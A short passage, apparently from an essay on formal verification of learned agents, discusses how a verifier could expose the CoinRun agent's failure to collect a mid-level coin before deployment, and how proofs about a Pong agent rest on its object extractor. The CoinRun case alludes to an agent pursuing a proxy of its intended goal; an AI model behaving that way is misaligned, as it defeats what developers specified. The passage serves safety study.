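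Proof would also help more with CoinRun than with Flash Fill, because CoinRun's reward function already contains a complete requirement and a spreadsheet user's examples do not. The requirement is that the agent picks up the coin in every level where it can. A verifier that could handle the network would return a level with the coin in the middle as a counterexample, and the developers would learn of the problem before deployment.

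Even a correct specification needs something outside the proof to connect its terms to the world. A proof that the Pong agent always moves toward the ball would rely on the object extractor for the ball's position, so it would not cover frames in which the extractor missed the ball. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents with simulated detection errors, including a 5% chance of missing an object, and the versions that kept their neural networks still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.
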